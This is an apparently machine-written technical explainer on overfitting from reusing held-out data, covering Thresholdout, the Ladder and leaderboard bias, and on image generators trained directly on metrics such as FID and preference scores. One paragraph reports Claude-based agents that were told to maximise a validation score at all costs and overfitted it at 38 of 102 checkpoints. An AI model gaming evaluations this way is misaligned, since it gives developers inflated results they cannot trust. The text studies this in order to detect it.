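Suppose a contest has 10,000 hidden labels, each set by a coin toss, so nobody can truly do better than 50%. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, and about half of them score above 50%, by 0.4 points on average. The contestant then submits the majority vote of those above-50% lists for each label. This submission scores about 57% on the leaderboard but would score 50% on new examples. With 10,000 lists, the majority vote would score about 71%. The false advantage grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of lists submitted and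 $n$ is the number of hidden labels.

Only the last of the contestant's 1,001 questions depended on earlier answers, yet its score is off by seven points, three times the margin for a thousand fixed questions. This is because the final list could have been any of $2^{1000}$ lists, depending on which guesses scored above 50%. Each possible list has its own chance of a misleading score, and the sum has to include them all, even though the contestant submits only one. With $k = 2^{1000}$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 19 points.

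Even honest researchers can overfit to held-out data by reusing it. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a scientist who checks many variables one at a time for a correlation with some outcome. The variables are unrelated to the outcome and to each other, but each shows a weak correlation by chance. The scientist then combines the variables, giving each the sign of its measured correlation, and tests the combination on the same data. The weak correlations add up, so the combination passes the test easily. Developers do something similar when they keep each small change that improves the validation score and then report the finished system's score on the same data. A company also does this when it repeats one safety test on successive snapshots of a model and adjusts the training in between.

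### What adaptive reuse costs in data

Asking such a series of questions of the same held-out data is called *adaptive reuse*. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began its general theory in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). In their set-up, an analyst wants to know the population averages of $m$ functions, each with values between 0 and 1. Accuracy, for example, is the average of a function that equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. An algorithm holds $n$ random examples and answers the questions one by one, and the analyst may choose each question after seeing all earlier answers. Every answer must be within a tolerance $\tau$ of the true average. The table shows how many examples this takes, leaving out constant factors.

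| How the analyst asks and the algorithm answers | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact averages | $\log m/\tau^2$ |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages from one dataset | at least in proportion to $m$ |
| Adaptive questions, averages with random noise added | $\sqrt{m}\,(\log m)^{3/2}/\tau^{5/2}$ |
| Questions in $r$ batches, each batch depending on earlier ones | $r\log m/\tau^2$ |

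Answering adaptive questions exactly takes about as much data as collecting a new sample for every question. Asking questions in batches takes much less. A team that tests 200 models, studies the results, and tests another 200 has used two batches. The special algorithm behind the last row works even without information about where each batch begins.

Noise makes the answers more reliable, which may seem odd. In the coin-toss contest, the contestant needed to know which lists scored above 50%, and the scores typically differed from 50% by only half a point. Noise of a few points would have hidden most of that information, but a model with a real advantage of 20 points would still have stood out.

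The formal tool is *differential privacy*, which computer scientists developed to protect personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example barely affects the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only such outputs can't tailor questions to particular examples, however cleverly they process the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that when questions are chosen this way, the averages on the dataset stay close to the population averages. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptive questions of this general kind.

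### Thresholdout

The same six researchers turned the theory into a practical procedure called Thresholdout. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the analyst may do anything with the training set but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm. Its settings are a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. All the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The algorithm runs as follows:

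1. Before the first question, add noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. For each question, check the budget. If it has run out, give no answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set, and draw new noise of scale $4\sigma$.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than the working threshold plus this noise, return the training average.
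5. If they differ by more, return the held-out average with noise of scale $\sigma$ added, lower the budget by one, and draw new noise for the working threshold.

In step 4 the analyst learns only that the two averages are close, because the number returned comes from the training set. The noise in the comparison prevents the analyst from working out the held-out average by asking many questions near the threshold. Step 5 releases more information, but it normally runs only when the analyst has overfitted the training set, and the budget limits how often it can run.

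To get every answer within $\tau$ with probability $1-\beta$, the analyst sets $T = 3\tau/4$ and $\sigma = \tau/(96\ln(4m/\beta))$. The guarantee lasts until the analyst has overfitted $B$ times, and the number of held-out examples it requires is of the order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

The total number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so questions that don't reveal overfitting barely increase the number of held-out examples needed. But the formula omits very large constants. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of ten points, a budget of ten and 95% confidence, the full version of the theorem requires about 17 million held-out examples. Using new data for every question would require about 530,000 in total. With the same tolerance, budget and confidence, Thresholdout's guarantee requires fewer examples than new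 data only beyond roughly 30,000 questions.

In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, the algorithm did well with much less data, although the settings were too weak for the proof to apply and the noise came from a normal distribution. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The analyst then took the $k$ of these variables with the strongest training correlations and had each vote on the label according to the sign of its correlation.

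By chance alone, about 500 of the 10,000 variables pass such a check. With $k=500$, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set. Its true accuracy was 50%, as a third, fresh set of examples confirmed. The agreement between training and held-out scores, which developers usually take as a good sign, was uninformative here because the analyst had used both sets to choose the variables. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have solved the problem.

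When the analyst consulted the held-out set through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, the false accuracy disappeared. The reported figure could still be off by up to four percentage points, because the algorithm returns the training score whenever it is within 0.04 of the held-out score. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a real but weak connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

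### Revealing less

The Generic Holdout of Nakkiran and Błasiok reveals only whether a hypothesis passes a test on the held-out data. The analyst may explore the rest of the data freely and submit up to $s$ hypotheses, but must stop once $k$ have passed. If each test wrongly passes a false hypothesis with probability at most $p$, the chance of confirming any false hypothesis is at most $s^k p$.

The case $k=1$ shows why this works. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the analyst submits the same hypotheses they would have submitted if told "fail" every time. Those hypotheses don't depend on the held-out data, so they are in effect fixed in advance. The developers in MacDermott's example discard every model that fails and stop at the first pass, so the same reasoning applies to them, provided they learn nothing else from the failures.

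Keeping the overall risk at 5% with 1,000 hypotheses requires a false-positive rate of 0.00005 per test if the analyst stops after one pass, and $5\times10^{-11}$ if the analyst stops after three. For typical tests, the stricter rate requires about 2.4 times as much data. The analyst also gives up learning how close a failed hypothesis came to passing in return for this protection. Reporting the strength of a confirmed effect requires another held-out set.

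The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for contests, releases a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. It rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so contestants don't learn the scores of submissions that fall short. With $k$ submissions and $n$ held-out examples, the error of the best score is at most of the order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On ordinary leaderboards, which publish every score almost exactly, it can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

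Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically, based on how much the difference between two submissions' errors varies. In simulated attacks on 4,000 hidden labels, it kept the bias small while the ordinary leaderboard's bias grew quickly. But a contestant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

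Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the Ladder's answer to a single bit, which tells the developer whether a model beat the previous best. The developer's choices can then depend on the validation data only through a sequence of yes-or-no answers, and the possible sequences can be counted. With 50 submissions, about 14 million sequences can lead up to a seventh improvement. Treating these like 14 million models fixed in advance gives a margin of 4.7 points with 5,000 validation examples. If the developer saw exact scores, each answer could take 5,001 values, and the same reasoning would give a margin of about 20 points for the fiftieth model.

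### How much overfitting happens in practice

The bounds describe the worst case, and most developers don't deliberately overfit their own test sets. Early evidence from Kaggle contests was mixed. Kaggle ranks contestants on one part of the hidden data during a contest and uses another part for the final ranking. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2015 that comparing the two sets of scores often revealed significant overfitting. The same year, Blum and Hardt found very little overfitting in a contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder in that contest hardly changed the top ten.

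Two larger studies followed in 2019. One group collected a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years, and another compared public and final scores across many Kaggle contests. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, improvements on the old benchmarks mostly carried over to fresh data, despite heavy reuse. Both studies examined models built by people, but AI agents can run far more experiments, so newer work has tested whether the same holds for models that agents build.

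Two related explanations may account for the good results. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use held-out data only to check whether a model clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rules. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods are easy to describe. A long search may end in a recipe of familiar choices, such as a standard architecture and optimiser, and a short recipe can reflect few quirks of the validation set.

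They tested this idea with agents based on Anthropic's model Claude on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. One agent searched for good models using validation scores. A second agent, with no access to the validation data or the first agent's code, tried to reproduce the result from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and largely matched the first agent's performance. In a separate experiment, agents that received only the one-bit answers did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

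Agents overfitted more when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on a further held-out set. These gains disappeared when a second agent tried to reproduce them from a short description. This check identified all the overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones. The low overfitting in ordinary use therefore seems to depend on restricting access to the validation data and on what the developer, human or AI, is trying to achieve.

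Other recent evidence is mixed. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared methods for choosing algorithms and hyperparameters over 200 rounds of search. Validation results were consistently a little better than test results, but using validation results instead would not have changed the main conclusions. *Compiled Agency* (2026), which has coding agents write programs that play strategy games, reports that its validation results fit what the theory predicts for reused held-out data.

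*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents Scientist World, the largest recent test of AI agents in this respect. It turns published machine-learning papers into tasks in which an agent tries to beat the paper's method. In "improve" mode the agent starts from a working copy of that method, and in "innovate" mode it starts from the problem alone. The agent can score its work on a visible set of measurements any number of times within a limit of 200 turns and 30 hours of GPU time. A second set stays outside its workspace until it has finished, when the system locks the agent's method and then runs the hidden evaluation.

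Across runs on ten tasks, the rank correlation between visible and hidden scores was 0.57 in improve mode and 0.69 in innovate mode (1 would mean identical rankings). The agent beat the paper's method on the visible measurements but did worse than it on the hidden ones in 8% of improve runs and 5% of innovate runs. Lu and colleagues conclude that gains usually hold on the hidden measurements, and the low reversal rates support this. But those rates don't include runs in which a large visible gain shrank to almost nothing, and correlations of this size are compatible with many such runs. Visible and hidden scores may also disagree for reasons other than overfitting, because the hidden set may contain different kinds of examples or use related but different metrics.

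The project's leaderboard scores average the visible and hidden results, so part of each score comes from measurements the agent could optimise directly. The researchers later used hidden scores as rewards to train a small model to propose research ideas. Those hidden sets are no longer held out for that model, so the researchers tested it on ten papers they had kept out of its training.

### Choosing a checkpoint or a setting

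Keeping the best of several checkpoints is a minor form of the same problem. If developers save the checkpoints on a fixed schedule and don't change the training in response to the scores, the comparisons are fixed in advance and reusing the data does little statistical harm. The selected checkpoint's score is still biased upward, as with the ten checkpoints and their lung shares, and on a small validation set this bias can be a large part of the reported gain.

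Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, are unusually open about having selected and tested a checkpoint on the same data. Their software framework uses a language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. To show that the grades can serve as a training reward, they trained a small language model for 50 steps and scored it every five steps on 81 validation prompts. The best of the ten checkpoints, at step 25, scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. A standard significance test gave $p=0.032$, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if training had no effect. They state that this figure ignores the selection among checkpoints, call it descriptive, and note that they had no independent test set.

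The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain. If training had done nothing and the ten scores had independent errors, the best checkpoint would still have appeared to gain about 0.026 on average, two thirds of the observed gain. The errors are probably correlated, because all the checkpoints answered the same prompts, so the actual bias is likely smaller. The usual correction for ten comparisons multiplies the $p$-value by ten, giving 0.32, which is too strict for the same reason. When Rao and Callison-Burch had both models answer the prompts again and used a different judge, the gain was 0.023, with $p=0.243$. They consider this inconclusive, since both the answers and the judge had changed. Scoring step 25 and the original model on a few hundred new prompts would have removed the selection bias.

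Developers can also plan for selection from the start. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, cover settings that developers choose after training, such as the confidence below which a system passes a case to a human. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the true error rate, or *risk*, with setting $\lambda$. The developers choose a limit $\alpha$ for the risk and a probability $\delta$ of getting the selection wrong. A valid procedure selects a setting $\hat\lambda$ such that

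$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The procedure starts from the assumption that every candidate setting is too risky, and accepts a setting only if fresh calibration data give strong enough evidence against that. With $K$ candidates and $n$ calibration examples, a simple version based on Hoeffding's inequality accepts a setting if its measured risk is at most

$$\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

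Suppose a hospital wants a pneumonia classifier to misdiagnose at most 10% of all X-rays, with uncertain ones passed to a doctor. It has 50 candidate confidence thresholds and accepts a 10% chance of choosing one that exceeds this limit. With 1,000 calibration X-rays, a threshold qualifies if its measured error rate is at most 4.4%. With 5,000, the cutoff rises to 7.5%. More precise statistical tests allow cutoffs closer to 10%. Because the guarantee covers all qualifying thresholds at once, the hospital can pick whichever of them sends the fewest X-rays to doctors. It may find that no threshold qualifies.

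Ordinary tuning takes the setting with the lowest measured risk and offers no such guarantee. In a demonstration by Farzaneh and Simeone with a risk limit of 20% and an allowed failure rate of 10%, this approach exceeded the limit more often than allowed, while the valid procedure did not. They stress that the selected setting need not be the best one and that the system will still make errors. The guarantee also doesn't cover equal performance under all conditions. In the hospital's case, the overall error rate could be below 10% while the rate for patients with chest drains was much higher.

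The guarantee also assumes that the calibration X-rays resemble the ones the hospital will see later, and that nobody used the calibration X-rays to choose the 50 thresholds. If no threshold qualifies, the team might study the errors and design 50 new thresholds around them. The new thresholds would then depend on the calibration data, and setting $K$ to 100 wouldn't correct for that. The team would need new X-rays to test them.

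## What happens when an evaluation metric becomes the training objective?

Developers who check a test score between training runs can adapt a model to it only as fast as they think of changes. But if the metric is part of the loss, it influences every weight update. Image generation is a good field for seeing the effects because researchers have relied on one metric for nearly a decade and recently learned to train on it directly, and anyone can judge the results by looking at the pictures.

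### The Fréchet Inception Distance

An image generator turns random noise into pictures, often of a requested kind, such as goldfish. Researchers usually evaluate it by comparing about 50,000 of its pictures with real photographs. They run all the images through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of a labelled collection called ImageNet. They ignore the class it predicts and keep the 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer, known as features. For each set of images they compute the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, is

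$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real, $g$ for generated, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the feature has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0 in photographs, and 2.5 and 0.8 in generated pictures, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

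A lower FID is better, and an FID of zero means that the feature means and covariances of the two image sets match. The sets can still look different, because the features omit much of each image, and the mean and covariance omit much about the features. FID describes a whole set rather than a single image, and it combines realism and variety in one number.

### Features shared by accident

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) gave an early warning that FID largely measures whether two sets of images contain the same ImageNet classes in the same proportions. This is because Inception computes its class scores from the features FID uses in only one simple step. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. In heatmaps of generated portraits, the regions that most influenced FID were typically outside the face, on things like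 seat belts and bow ties.

Researchers lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of an image generator's output without changing the generator. They generated 250,000 pictures, then drew 50,000 of them using sampling weights adjusted to minimise FID. FID fell by 66% for faces, from 5.30 to 1.78, and by 72% for pictures of places. A drop that large would normally count as a breakthrough, but the selected pictures looked no better. Those with the highest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the lowest. When the researchers computed the same distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4% for faces and 11% for places.

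FID can also be misleading by accident, without a deliberate choice of outputs. In a generative adversarial network, the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The discriminator in one such system, Projected FastGAN, is built on a network already trained to classify ImageNet. Projected FastGAN's FID for faces was similar to that of an older system, StyleGAN2, but its faces were more distorted. Human raters in an earlier study had also preferred StyleGAN2, which scored better on the CLIP version of the distance too.

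Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute this to an accidental leak of ImageNet features. The discriminator's network and Inception had learned the same classification task, so both respond to the same details. A discriminator that is sensitive to seat belts trains the generator to produce them as often as they appear in the photographs, and FID falls because Inception is sensitive to them too. This happened even though neither FID nor Inception was used in training. As in the X-ray example, training and evaluation had something in common, but here it was the task the two networks had learned instead of a program.

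Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID useful for spotting failed training runs and tracking a single run's progress. They advised particular care when comparing different designs, and recommended a check using features from a network not trained on ImageNet.

### Putting the distance into the loss

Every operation in the FID formula has a gradient, so in principle a generator can train on FID directly. The obstacle is sample size, because reliably estimating the covariance of 2,048 features takes tens of thousands of images, and a training step usually handles about a thousand at most.

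In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) added FID to the ordinary loss of three GANs, using only 128 images per step. FID improved in all three. For one, trained on small photographs, it fell from 21.8 to 11.5, better than two newer systems with improved designs (13.4 and 14.7). The researchers also checked whether the pictures had improved and found some that had, including one of a headless dog that gained a head. These examples show that the pictures can improve, but not how often they do.

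Six years later, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a way round the sample-size problem. Their method, FD-loss, separates the images used to estimate the distance from the smaller batch that carries gradients. It fine-tunes a finished generator by repeating four steps:

1. The generator makes 1,024 images, and Inception computes their features.
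2. The program adds these to a queue of features from recent steps, for example the latest 50,000.
3. It computes the distance between the whole queue and the real photographs, whose mean and covariance it has stored.
4. It computes gradients through the 1,024 new images only, treating the older features as constants, and adjusts the generator.

A second version replaces the queue with running averages. If $\mu_{\text{batch}}$ is the mean for the new images, the estimate after step $t$ is

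$$\mu_t=\beta\,\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

and a similar average of the products of features gives the covariance. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.999, so an image's influence fades over roughly a thousand steps.

The size of this population affects the result. Yang and colleagues started from a small generator with an FID of 3.31. Training on each batch alone raised it to 3.84, but a queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89 and the running averages lowered it to 0.81. With a queue of 500,000, many of the stored features came from outdated versions of the generator, and FID fell only to 1.22. The generator processed no photographs in this phase and learned about real images only from one mean and one covariance, about two million numbers in all.

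The largest generators reached an FID of 0.72 against ImageNet's training photographs while producing each image in a single pass through the network, whereas many other generators take dozens or hundreds of passes. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are real, have an FID of 1.68 against the same training photographs. By FID alone, the generated images resemble the training photographs more closely than other real ImageNet photographs do, although people can still tell the generated images from real ones.

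This result arose because training had pushed the generator towards exactly this mean and covariance, while nobody had picked the validation photographs to match them. Below about 1.68, a lower FID is therefore a poor guide to realism. Several generators had already scored below that without being trained on FID.

### Did the pictures improve?

Nothing in the method requires Inception. Yang and colleagues repeated the training with features from newer networks, some of which had learned from captions or from unlabelled images. They also proposed a broader metric. For each feature network $\phi$, it divides the generated pictures' distance from the training photographs by the validation photographs' distance from them:

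$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

Real validation photographs have a ratio of 1, and a ratio of 2 means twice their distance. Averaging the ratios over six networks gives FDr⁶. The table shows results for versions of the small generator. CLIP has its own column because none of these versions trained on it.

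| Features in the loss | FID | FDr⁶ | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features gave the lowest FID and the smallest improvement in both of the other columns. Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID and more than halved the CLIP ratio. Yang and colleagues also judged from sample images that the generators trained on newer networks produced objects with better structure than the one with the lowest FID, so a developer choosing by FID would have rejected the generators that looked better.

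FDr⁶ is not entirely independent either, because it includes networks that some of the generators trained on. The largest one-step generator, trained on three of these networks combined, has an FDr⁶ of 1.89. Its average ratio is 1.09 over those three networks and 2.69 over the other three, which include CLIP at 5.77. The researchers describe FDr⁶ as more robust than FID but no substitute for human judgement.

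Seventeen participants compared grids of nine pictures without knowing which model had produced them, and cast 2,929 valid votes. In all three families of generators, they preferred the version trained with FD-loss to the original. One of these families normally needs about 200 passes per image, and one of its models produced unrecognisable output when run with a single pass, with an FID of 292. Training with FD-loss turned such models into one-pass generators, and participants preferred their images to those the original models produced with all their passes. The network learned to produce recognisable objects in one pass from a loss made of means and covariances, which would hardly be possible if these distances had little to do with image quality. Participants still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images.

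However, the trained generators in the vote all used the combination of three networks, so the vote doesn't establish that training on FID alone improves pictures. The evidence for that is mixed. For the small generator in the table, the CLIP ratio improved slightly, and Yang and colleagues report that the pictures looked better than before. In the family that used to need many passes, training on Inception alone improved FID but worsened FDr⁶ at all three model sizes. For the largest, FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72 while FDr⁶ rose from 7.66 to 10.18. The move to a single pass may account for some of the rise in FDr⁶. But the same model trained on the combination also used a single pass, and its FDr⁶ was 2.65, so the choice of features mattered.

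The researchers also deliberately pushed the standard metrics to an extreme. They raised the learning rate a hundredfold and optimised the Inception Score, an older metric that is high when Inception classifies the pictures confidently and finds many different classes. The small generator reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID fell from 3.31 to 2.09. Both standard metrics had improved, but the pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and the generator's FDr⁶ was 50.66.

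### Scores under features left out of training

The comparisons so far are between finished generators. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the scores during a single training run with Inception features in the loss. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking". In another demonstration, they left a generator unchanged and learned one fixed noise pattern to add to every picture. The noise was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

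They explain that a fixed feature network always misses the same kinds of difference. Once the generator has corrected the differences that affect the features, it can keep lowering the distance while leaving other errors unchanged or making them worse. Their remedy, Adversarial Fréchet Distance (AdvFD), adds a feature network that keeps training. Training alternates between the generator, which reduces the distance under this network, and the network itself, which increases the distance again and so exposes differences that the fixed networks miss. The added network could also increase the distance just by enlarging all its features, since multiplying them by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. To prevent this, the method rescales the features at each step so that those of real photographs have a standard spread.

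The next table shows the average ratio over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, three networks that no version trained on. JiT is the family that used to need many passes, and pMF is a family of one-pass generators.

| Generator | Original | FD-loss | AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT, small | 15.06 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT, medium | 10.27 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT, large | 9.07 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF, small | 11.82 | 4.49 | 4.42 |
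| pMF, medium | 7.62 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF, large | 6.09 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

AdvFD was better in every row, but its gains over FD-loss were large only for JiT. FD-loss alone, here using three networks combined, cut the ratios by more than 40% in every case. For these generators, most of the improvement in the trained scores was accompanied by real improvement on other measures, and the hacking that Gao, Zhou and colleagues describe occurred in addition to it.

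For the small JiT model, the main result uses whichever of four tested strengths of the added term had the best held-out ratio. Choosing it this way makes the figure of 6.03 slightly optimistic, but all four strengths did better than FD-loss.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues also gave FD-loss as much computing time as AdvFD. The longer training slightly raised the small JiT model's average ratio over the untrained networks, from 8.45 to 8.63, and they conclude that more optimisation of the same fixed targets is not enough. But FID also rose, from 1.00 to 1.71, even though Inception was part of the loss. Hacking the metric would have lowered FID, so the longer run seems to have failed in a more ordinary way, such as unstable training.

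### When better pictures have a worse FID

FID can also worsen while individual pictures improve, even if nobody trains on it. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) examined this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures from text by starting with noise and refining it in steps. A setting called guidance controls how closely the picture follows the text. More steps or stronger guidance raised the pictures' ImageReward, a score from a model trained on human preferences, but worsened FID when the reference photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

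To find out why, Lee and Kim split the distance into parts. The formula for FID gives the average squared distance that points must move to turn one bell-shaped cloud of features into the other by the cheapest route. If $T(x)$ is the place to which a point $x$ moves, the share of the distance along a direction $w$ in feature space is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=E\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]$$

and the shares along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the FID. With 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and 24% of it lay along a single direction out of 2,048. By comparing this direction with a list of 24 photographic concepts, the researchers found that it mostly corresponds to simple composition. The generated pictures tend to have a single clear subject, whereas COCO's photographs are often cluttered. As the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, the pictures became simpler still, and this one direction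 accounted for two thirds of the increase in FID.

FID measured a real difference between the generated pictures and COCO, but the difference had little to do with how good each picture was. Training a generator to minimise this distance would push it towards clutter, and a developer who tuned the number of steps by FID would choose fewer steps and get worse pictures. Changing the feature network wouldn't necessarily help, because Lee and Kim found that simple composition was also the main direction with DINOv2 features. ImageReward is also only a stand-in for human judgement, but there is an independent reason to trust it on the number of steps, because more steps reduce the numerical error in each picture.

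### Training on predicted preferences

FID compares sets of images, but many developers now train generators using models that score one image at a time. PickScore was trained on people's choices between two images made for the same text prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how highly people would rate an image's appearance, regardless of the prompt.

Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on such scores with a method designed to limit unnecessary changes. For each prompt, the model generates a group of pictures. The best quarter or so stay as they are. For each of the others, the method proposes three changes of different sizes in the direction that raises the score fastest. If $x$ is the picture and $y$ a changed version, it picks the version with the highest value of

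$$J(y)=\min\{R(y),\kappa\}-\frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2\tau}$$

where $R$ is the score, $\kappa$ a cap beyond which a higher score earns nothing, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving further from the original. If no change is worth its price, the picture stays as it is. The model then trains towards the selected versions.

Saini and colleagues deliberately trained well past their usual stopping point. The table gives their results on 136 prompts that were not used in designing the method. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and HPSv3, like ImageReward, is a model of human preferences. Diversity is the average difference between pictures for the same prompt, and the last column is the distance from the original model's pictures made from the same noise.

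| Trained on | Updates | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20.62 | 5.16 | −0.49 | −6.58 | 0.239 | 0.568 | 0 |
| PickScore | 50 | 23.15 | 6.15 | 0.81 | 2.93 | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.457 |
| PickScore | 100 | 23.47 | 6.21 | 0.95 | 3.02 | 0.265 | 0.252 | 0.469 |
| PickScore | 150 | 23.65 | 6.28 | 0.99 | 3.31 | 0.266 | 0.240 | 0.476 |
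| PickScore | 200 | 23.78 | 6.22 | 1.04 | 3.34 | 0.270 | 0.238 | 0.474 |
| Aesthetic | 50 | 19.90 | 8.84 | −0.84 | −5.90 | 0.155 | 0.200 | 0.634 |
| Aesthetic | 100 | 18.91 | 9.35 | −1.27 | −6.28 | 0.123 | 0.198 | 0.677 |
| Aesthetic | 150 | 18.58 | 9.53 | −1.48 | −6.76 | 0.107 | 0.185 | 0.695 |
| Aesthetic | 200 | 18.43 | 9.66 | −1.56 | −6.71 | 0.099 | 0.192 | 0.703 |

Training on the aesthetic predictor raised its score from 5.2 to 9.7, while the match between picture and prompt fell by more than half, which is unsurprising because the predictor ignores the prompt. PickScore and ImageReward fell at every measurement. HPSv3 rose a little at first and ended almost where it began, so the researchers overstate the result when they write that every other evaluator "collapses". However, HPSv3 had little room to fall, because these tests ran without guidance and the original model already scored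 very badly in that setting. With guidance, the original model scores 2.85 on HPSv3.

Training on PickScore went much better, and all four of the other scores rose with it. The first 50 updates produced 80% of the total gain in PickScore, 96% of the gain in HPSv3 and 93% of the gain in the aesthetic score. After that, PickScore kept rising and ImageReward and CLIPScore improved slowly, but HPSv3 and the aesthetic score barely moved. In a second run of the same length, HPSv3 peaked at update 60.

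Some of the early gain only makes up for the missing guidance. On the same prompts, the original model with guidance has an ImageReward of 0.87 and a CLIPScore of 0.284, close to or above the trained model's scores without guidance after 200 updates. But training also helped when both models used guidance, with a version trained for 100 larger updates scoring 7.30 on HPSv3, compared with 2.85 for the original. The variety of its pictures was less than half the original's, falling from 0.321 to 0.143. Many of them also have stronger colours, which the researchers trace to a preference in the reward.

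The two runs fit the rise-and-fall curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found with language models. The PickScore run seems to reach the flat part of the curve by 200 updates. In the aesthetic predictor run, most other scores were already falling by the first measurement. Saini and colleagues point out that their penalty on large changes can't prevent this decline. The penalty only ensures that each selected change raises the training reward enough to outweigh it, and the aesthetic predictor gave high rewards to pictures that no longer matched their prompts.

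### What the score still shows

A metric in the loss still measures how well the optimisation worked. After 100 updates with the same amount of data, MEND reached a PickScore of 24.03, compared with 23.92 and 23.43 for two rival methods that also trained on PickScore. This is fair evidence that MEND raises PickScore more efficiently. Yang and colleagues also knew from a poor score that one version of their method had failed, because FID rose to 3.84 when they trained on single batches.

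A metric used as a training objective is much less useful for comparing models trained on different objectives. Saini and colleagues trained one model on PickScore and another on ImageReward. The first has the higher PickScore (24.03 against 22.33) and the second has the higher ImageReward (1.51 against 1.13), so neither metric can show which model makes better pictures.

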